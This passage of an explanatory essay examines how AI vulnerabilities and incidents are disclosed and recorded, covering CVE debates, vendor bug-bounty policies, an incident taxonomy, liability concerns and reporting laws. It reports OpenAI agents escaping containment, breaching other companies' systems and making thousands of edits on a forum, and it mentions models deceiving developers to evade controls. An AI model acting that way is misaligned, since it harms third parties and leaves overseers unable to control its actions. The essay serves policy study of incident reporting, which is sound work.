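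The chip company NVIDIA accepts that difference but draws another conclusion. Its September 2025 post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE should continue to cover the software around a model, but not the model itself. The post draws a comparison with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The database runs the commands as designed, and the vulnerability is in the website, which should have filtered the text. Likewise, NVIDIA argues, a model that misreads an altered road sign is applying its parameters as trained, and the application has failed to detect the altered input.

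NVIDIA proposes two tests for a model-level CVE. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects nearly every case to fail both tests. The one exception it allows is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that people can identify and stop using.

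The second test is a good one, because an identifier that records only that a language model can be manipulated wouldn't help anybody. But the SQL comparison holds only if the application's developer can do the filtering. Developers know how to separate a search term from a database command, but they have no equally dependable way to recognise every image that will fool a vision model. A carmaker could add a second sensor or check the light against other traffic to reduce the danger, but the weakness would remain. And if the carmaker bought its model from another company, the record would be filed against the carmaker under NVIDIA's rule, even when only the supplier can retrain the model.

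Researchers at CERT/CC have been more willing to extend the existing system to AI. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explore how vulnerability management might adapt if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Carnegie Mellon University, which houses CERT/CC, later founded what Infosecurity Magazine (2024) described as the world's first AI security incident response team. CERT/CC staff followed in August 2024 by publishing their lessons from coordinating AI disclosures.

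That team now helps to review reports from FLARE-AI. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, told the university that its experts can check other vendors' products for a weakness that a reporter has seen in only one. This partly solves the problem of shared weaknesses, because a coordinator can handle one report for many firms even if a single CVE entry would describe the weakness poorly. The university's account also compares AI with industrial control systems and cloud computing, which had to merge with security practice earlier.

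RAND's July 2026 report supports both positions. Alhajjar and colleagues identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws, and found that many can be only partly patched. They advise treating some as structural risks, which a company manages with monitoring and limits on use. This is close to the diagnosis in *Mind the Gap*. They also want criteria for bringing AI weaknesses into existing vulnerability frameworks, which is closer to CERT/CC's remedy.

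### What AI companies accept

Companies decide in practice where vulnerability disclosure fits AI when they choose which reports to accept. Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks.

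Among the policies that did mention AI, acceptance depended a lot on how the company described the problem. This table gives Piao and colleagues' counts for some of the types:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
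| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented content) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they show a fairly clear pattern of companies accepting problems that would count as security failures in any product and mostly rejecting those that involve a model producing output it shouldn't. Their explanations resemble the differences described in *Mind the Gap*. OpenAI's policy described model safety issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Meta excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

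Piao and colleagues offer two interpretations of this. The first is that AI vulnerabilities are like any others. A company should fix a leak of customer data whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt. The only difference is that people expect AI companies to prevent harm, whereas nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. The second is that AI needs its own rules, which is why some companies direct AI reports to a separate address. The companies with the most experience of handling vulnerabilities, including Google and Microsoft, are also among those with the most detailed AI policies.

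The study also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AIID that involved the same vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The AIID relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably over-represents misinformation and misses attacks that companies fixed quietly. Even so, a large share of the recorded harm is of a kind that most vendors' security teams have not agreed to review. Adding AI products to an existing bug bounty would not change that unless the company also changed its definition of a bug.

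A company may fix AI flaws even if its disclosure policy doesn't mention them. The maker of Cursor, an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, although its policy never mentions AI. A policy that does cover AI may offer less than it seems to. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their bounty programmes for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get express consent before publishing. Secrecy is reasonable for that subject, but coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication, and under these terms the findings might never be published.

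### The strain on CVE records

The volume of vulnerability reports is also a problem for ordinary software. NIST (2026), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST's staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not keep up with submissions.

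On 15 April 2026, NIST therefore began prioritizing the groups described earlier. It moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the authority that submitted the CVE had already supplied one. Users can ask for a particular record by email.

CVE numbering has kept up, and all CVEs still enter the database, but the experts who add product lists and scores fell behind. This weakens the contrast that Bieringer and colleagues draw between software and AI, since both now produce more reports than people can analyse. The backlog also makes their remedy harder to carry out, because they want AI reports to contain much more information than a CVE record does. The hypothetical model above, with its one failure in a million, would alone generate almost as many cases in a year as NIST's staff processed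 in their best year.

### Linking vulnerabilities to incidents

The current 2026 version of the preprint, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, is the group's attempt to design such a report. Its ten authors include people from Microsoft, Qualcomm and Germany's federal cybersecurity office. They first asked 12 experts what they would want in a reporting scheme, then designed one with two linked records.

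The vulnerability record describes the weakness and the affected system. It lists the exact model version, the intended use, the kind of attack, and the origins of the data, weights and code. The incident record covers a particular event, including how people were using the system, what access the attacker had, which defences were in place and what harm followed. It also has a field for whether the same thing could happen to other AI systems.

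Vulnerabilities and incidents have a many-to-many relationship. In the colour example, one vulnerability might cause two incidents, a car crash and a theft at a checkout. A single crash might also require two vulnerabilities, one in the vision model and another in the backup sensor. The AIID's variants, by contrast, group similar events under an incident number, so the common cause has no record of its own.

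Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident narrowly, as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. Their form also records the attacker's malicious intent. The scheme therefore excludes a lawyer who innocently files cases invented by a chatbot, and an attack that nearly caused harm, although the AIID would accept both. A vulnerability record, by contrast, can cover a weakness that has harmed nobody.

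In a small pilot, two authors tried the form on 16 incidents and revised it, then three authors independently tagged five more. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used. Two people who each chose six tags and agreed on five would score about the same. Bieringer and colleagues call this good agreement, but the coders had helped to write the form, and outsiders might well agree less. The coders differed most over how to classify harm. They also disagreed about whether an incident could spread to other systems, the field that a coordinator would use to decide whom else to warn.

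ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so the paper recommends it only as an aid to human tagging and prefers filling in fields automatically from model cards. That could save time recording the model's version and intended use, but a model card cannot show what an attacker did or who was hurt.

ETSI, a European standards body, chose the taxonomy in late 2025 as the basis for a standard on exchanging information about AI security incidents. The paper describes the taxonomy as already adopted in one place and as awaiting acceptance in another, so the final standard may differ from the paper's form. Some early readers found the form bureaucratic, and the paper leaves open which fields should be compulsory.

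The taxonomy does not yet cover AI agents, which use other programs and act with little supervision, or systems that combine several models. In early 2026 the group was consulting another 20 experts about extending it to agents. The group had already argued in *Mind the Gap* that agents make several of the seven differences worse. An agent can produce a harmful output because of a state it has reached rather than a malicious input, and if it contains several models, it is harder to tell which one was at fault.

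## Legal liability and who should collect AI incident data

A good AI incident report describes a harm, the people who suffered it and the part an AI system played. Anyone suing the system's maker has to prove much the same things. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that this overlap helps explain why so few companies and governments collect and share AI incident data. McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) expecting many organisations to keep and exchange such records, but eight years later that has mostly not happened.

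### How an incident record becomes evidence

The argument starts from tort law, under which people sue over harm that others have done to them. To win damages, including in product liability cases over defective products, a claimant must establish harm, and an incident record documents harm. In American lawsuits, each side can also demand relevant internal documents from the other, a process called discovery. A company that writes a frank account of how its chatbot hurt somebody may therefore be creating the plaintiff's strongest evidence, so the companies that understand AI failures best have the most reason not to document them.

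In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. A House Democrat has proposed a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

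Security data is politically easier to collect than data on harm. A CVE entry describes what an attacker could do, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and a company generally benefits from hearing about a weakness before attackers do. Governments have helped coordinate such data for decades. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which collects data on dangerous products, had to fight for the authority to do so, and McGregor notes that its authority is still contested. No US agency has traditionally tracked the harms of software in this way.

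There is good evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviewed nine safety-critical American industries and found that people and companies commonly give fear of liability as a top reason for not reporting. In one survey it cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery.

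The evidence that security is different is weaker. Wei and Heim also cite research by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods on firms that keep fewer records because they fear litigation, and that research was about cyberattacks. Customers sue companies that leak their data, so a company has similar reasons to keep quiet about a damaging hack and a damaging accident.

McGregor's contrast therefore works well for vulnerabilities, which need not have hurt anyone, but less well for security incidents. Under the taxonomy McGregor's group published in 2026, an event is an AI security incident only if it leads to harm. A company reporting one would have to describe an injury or a loss, just as it would on a general incident form. It could blame an attacker, which may make the report less embarrassing, but a plaintiff could still argue that the company's security was negligent.

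### Advice to companies and governments

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't add to the company's liability. For example, if a customer complained that they lost a lawsuit because a legal chatbot invented a court case, the company's lawyers might require the chatbot to check every citation against a database of real cases. The engineers would know what to build without anyone circulating a memo about the customer. McGregor is working with Arcadia Impact, a non-profit, on how to organise this.

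The approach has drawbacks. Engineers may need details that the lawyers leave out, such as what the customer typed and how often the same thing has happened to others. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers who direct the response to a cyberattack often discourage written reports, which makes it harder to learn from the attack. Legal protection is also limited, since American law can shield a client's communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts. And if the approach does keep evidence out of court, injured people will find it harder to win compensation they may deserve.

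At best, a requirement that stays inside one company would improve that company's products without adding to a shared record. McGregor founded the AIID because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, and such a requirement can't prevent that. Companies already collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws. These aren't described in terms of harm and may be easier to share.

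McGregor thinks governments should start by collecting AI security incidents and expand to other AI incidents only once they have the capacity. He also asks them to label the data explicitly as AI security incidents. Calling a government database simply "AI incidents" would lead readers to think it also covered accidents and discrimination, so its totals would make AI look safer than it is.

In a talk at a NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor mentioned that governments could also start with their own AI systems. They use a lot of AI, so they have a direct interest in recording its accidents and malfunctions. A tax office, for example, could log the errors of its fraud detection system without persuading any company to admit fault. The office would still have reason to fear lawsuits and bad press, but a legislature could order it to keep the log. The June recommendations don't develop this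 idea, although it would cover some accidents that a security database leaves out.

### The three classes and the guardrail rule

The NIST talk sorted the field into three classes:

- **Security:** somebody attacks an AI system, or could. This class includes vulnerabilities and threats as well as incidents.
- **Misuse:** somebody uses an AI system to cause harm intentionally, as in deepfake fraud.
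- **Unintentional harm:** an AI system has an accident, failure or malfunction, or there is a hazard that could lead to one.

McGregor's example of the security class was Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016 after Twitter users set out to provoke it. So a security database could include offensive output, as well as stolen data and hacked servers, if somebody attacked the system to produce that output.

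McGregor also argued that misuse becomes a security matter when a model has guardrails, which are controls that stop it from answering certain requests. If somebody gets a company's hosted model to answer a request it is supposed to refuse, that is a security incident. This makes sense from the company's side because the user has defeated a control, the company may have logs showing how, and its security staff can try to fix the weakness.

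The rule gives a strange result for models without guardrails. If a fraudster tricks a hosted service that normally refuses to clone voices without consent into imitating a finance director for a phone call, the service has had a security incident. If the fraudster instead downloads an unrestricted model and runs it at home, there is no control to defeat and no company to see the request. The rule counts this only as misuse, even though the call may be identical and the victim may lose the same amount of money.

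A government that collected only security incidents would record the first fraud and miss the second. A hosting company could also reduce its count of security incidents by removing guardrails, since no guardrail is breached when the model answers a request it is allowed to answer. These counts would help improve particular guardrails but would be a bad measure of how much harm people do with AI.

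It also isn't clear what "not supposed to" covers. If it includes the company's terms of use, almost any fraud committed with a hosted model would be a security incident, because most large AI companies prohibit fraud. If it covers only technical controls, whether the fraud counts depends on how many controls the company has built.

Most AI companies don't yet apply the rule in their disclosure policies. The vendors that Piao and colleagues studied excluded jailbreaks more often than they accepted them, even though a jailbreak is the clearest case of a user getting past a guardrail.

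### What a security database would miss

The AIID was built to record many events that have no attacker. One example is the British traffic camera that mistook the text on a shirt for a number plate. Another is any misidentification by the facial recognition cameras at Palestinian checkpoints, where the system's operators are the ones accused of doing harm. Discrimination is usually not a security problem either, because a biased hiring system can reject people unfairly without anyone tampering with it.

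McGregor answers that governments can broaden their collection later. CVE's history is not encouraging, because CVE still covers only security more than 25 years after it began. Even if governments expanded from security to safety, they might still miss rights violations. Wei and Heim found that most safety reporting systems in the industries they studied do not support reports of rights violations.

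A government could still reasonably start with only a security database, because trying to collect everything may provoke opposition from companies and end with it collecting nothing. A working security database would at least have staff, software and some trust. This political judgement may well be right for the United States. In the meantime, the AIID and similar projects would have more to do, since nobody else would be recording the accidents.

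### OpenAI's published incidents

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 are a partial counterexample to the claim that companies don't share incident data. In September and October it published at least ten cases of its AI agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports four of them, which involved financial, medical and government data. The cases count as unintentional harm, since nobody had attacked OpenAI's systems or set out to misuse them. McGregor considers this class of harm the most difficult for companies to discuss.

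OpenAI was less open about incidents at first. By the end of July, the OECD's automated monitor had an entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), which described breaches at companies including Hugging Face and Modal. In early September, outside researchers documented how OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known about this for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it chose not to publish the case because it was similar to ones it had already shared. It also conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

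The first six reports under a new disclosure framework followed in mid-September, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical", but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

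OpenAI's agent reports show that a large AI company can publish unflattering records during a wave of lawsuits, but OpenAI published them under pressure and chose which cases to include. The known victims were mostly organisations whose systems the agents had entered. A detailed account of a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager would be a much greater legal risk, and the reports don't show that OpenAI would publish one. McGregor's argument still holds in a narrower form, which is that companies withhold the most when a personal injury claim is likely.

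Other companies may share even less. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, includes two cases that companies supplied on condition of anonymity. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

The OpenAI cases are also a problem for McGregor's advice to governments. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, the victim has had a security incident, but the AI system was the intruder, not the target. A database limited to attacks on AI systems would exclude such break-ins, and so could have missed some of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026. To include them, its definition of security would also have to cover attacks by AI systems.

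### What the law already requires

Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

The EU's AI Act begins with harm. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
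- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Mind the Gap* pointed out that these reports concern harm and impact and don't have to explain how an attack worked. The EU's approach is therefore nearly the opposite of the one McGregor recommends, and it has included rights violations from the start.

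California's SB 53 has a higher threshold. Developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers cases where someone dies or is injured because a model's weights were stolen or tampered with, or because of a loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident without harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

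Most of what the AIID records would fall below this threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover OpenAI's agent incidents either. Johnston wants legislators to expand those laws because voluntary disclosure has limits.

Mandatory reporting also has limits, especially if companies can interpret the threshold themselves. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach notification. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the intruders had also taken the key. A word like "serious" in a reporting rule gives AI companies similar discretion.

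### An independent collector

*Mind the Gap*, which McGregor co-wrote a year before the June post, called for an independent third party to oversee AI security reporting and advise those affected. One reason for independence was that in April 2025, the US government contract that pays MITRE to run CVE came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. Much of the world's vulnerability management depends on CVE, so a plan in which governments collect AI incidents first could have the same weakness.

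The two positions are compatible if a government pays for the database but somebody else runs it. In aviation, for example, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1975. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than 2 million reports.

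Wei and Heim caution that this has not worked everywhere. NASA runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022. AI companies compete fiercely and guard their technical details, so they may behave more like the railways. Protection from a regulator would also do little about private lawsuits, the problem McGregor describes. To address that problem, a legislature would have to limit the use of incident reports in court and decide how injured people could still get the evidence they need.

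The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) offers a possible compromise. NIST, which is not a regulator, could have a university or research institution maintain the planned flaw database, though the amendment provides no money for this. The amendment defines a flaw in nearly the same words as FLARE-AI and specifies that something can be a flaw without malicious intent or related harm. A company could therefore report a flaw without admitting that it had hurt anyone.

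The bill is much more cautious about incidents. NIST would only convene interested parties to consider voluntary tracking, draw up definitions that separate security incidents from safety incidents, and assess whether tracking is worth the cost. It would report to Congress within three years. McGregor welcomed the bill as a way to extend security practice while leaving room for safety data. The bill starts with flaws, which are easier to record than AI security incidents because no one has to have been harmed.

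The bill's sponsors have mostly presented it as a security measure. Rep. Deborah Ross's office compared it with the National Vulnerability Database. A 2024 predecessor had "Incident Reporting" in its title instead of the new bill's "Flaw Reporting". That version also passed the committee, according to Ross's office, but never became law.

A rival House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make reporting compulsory. PYMNTS reports that AI companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department after discovering certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. The bill comes much closer than H.R. 9333 to covering OpenAI's agents, but it would also require the kind of record that McGregor thinks companies are most reluctant to create.

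The Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists it as reported favourably with the substitute text, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) mentions no votes against it. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If H.R. 9333 does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
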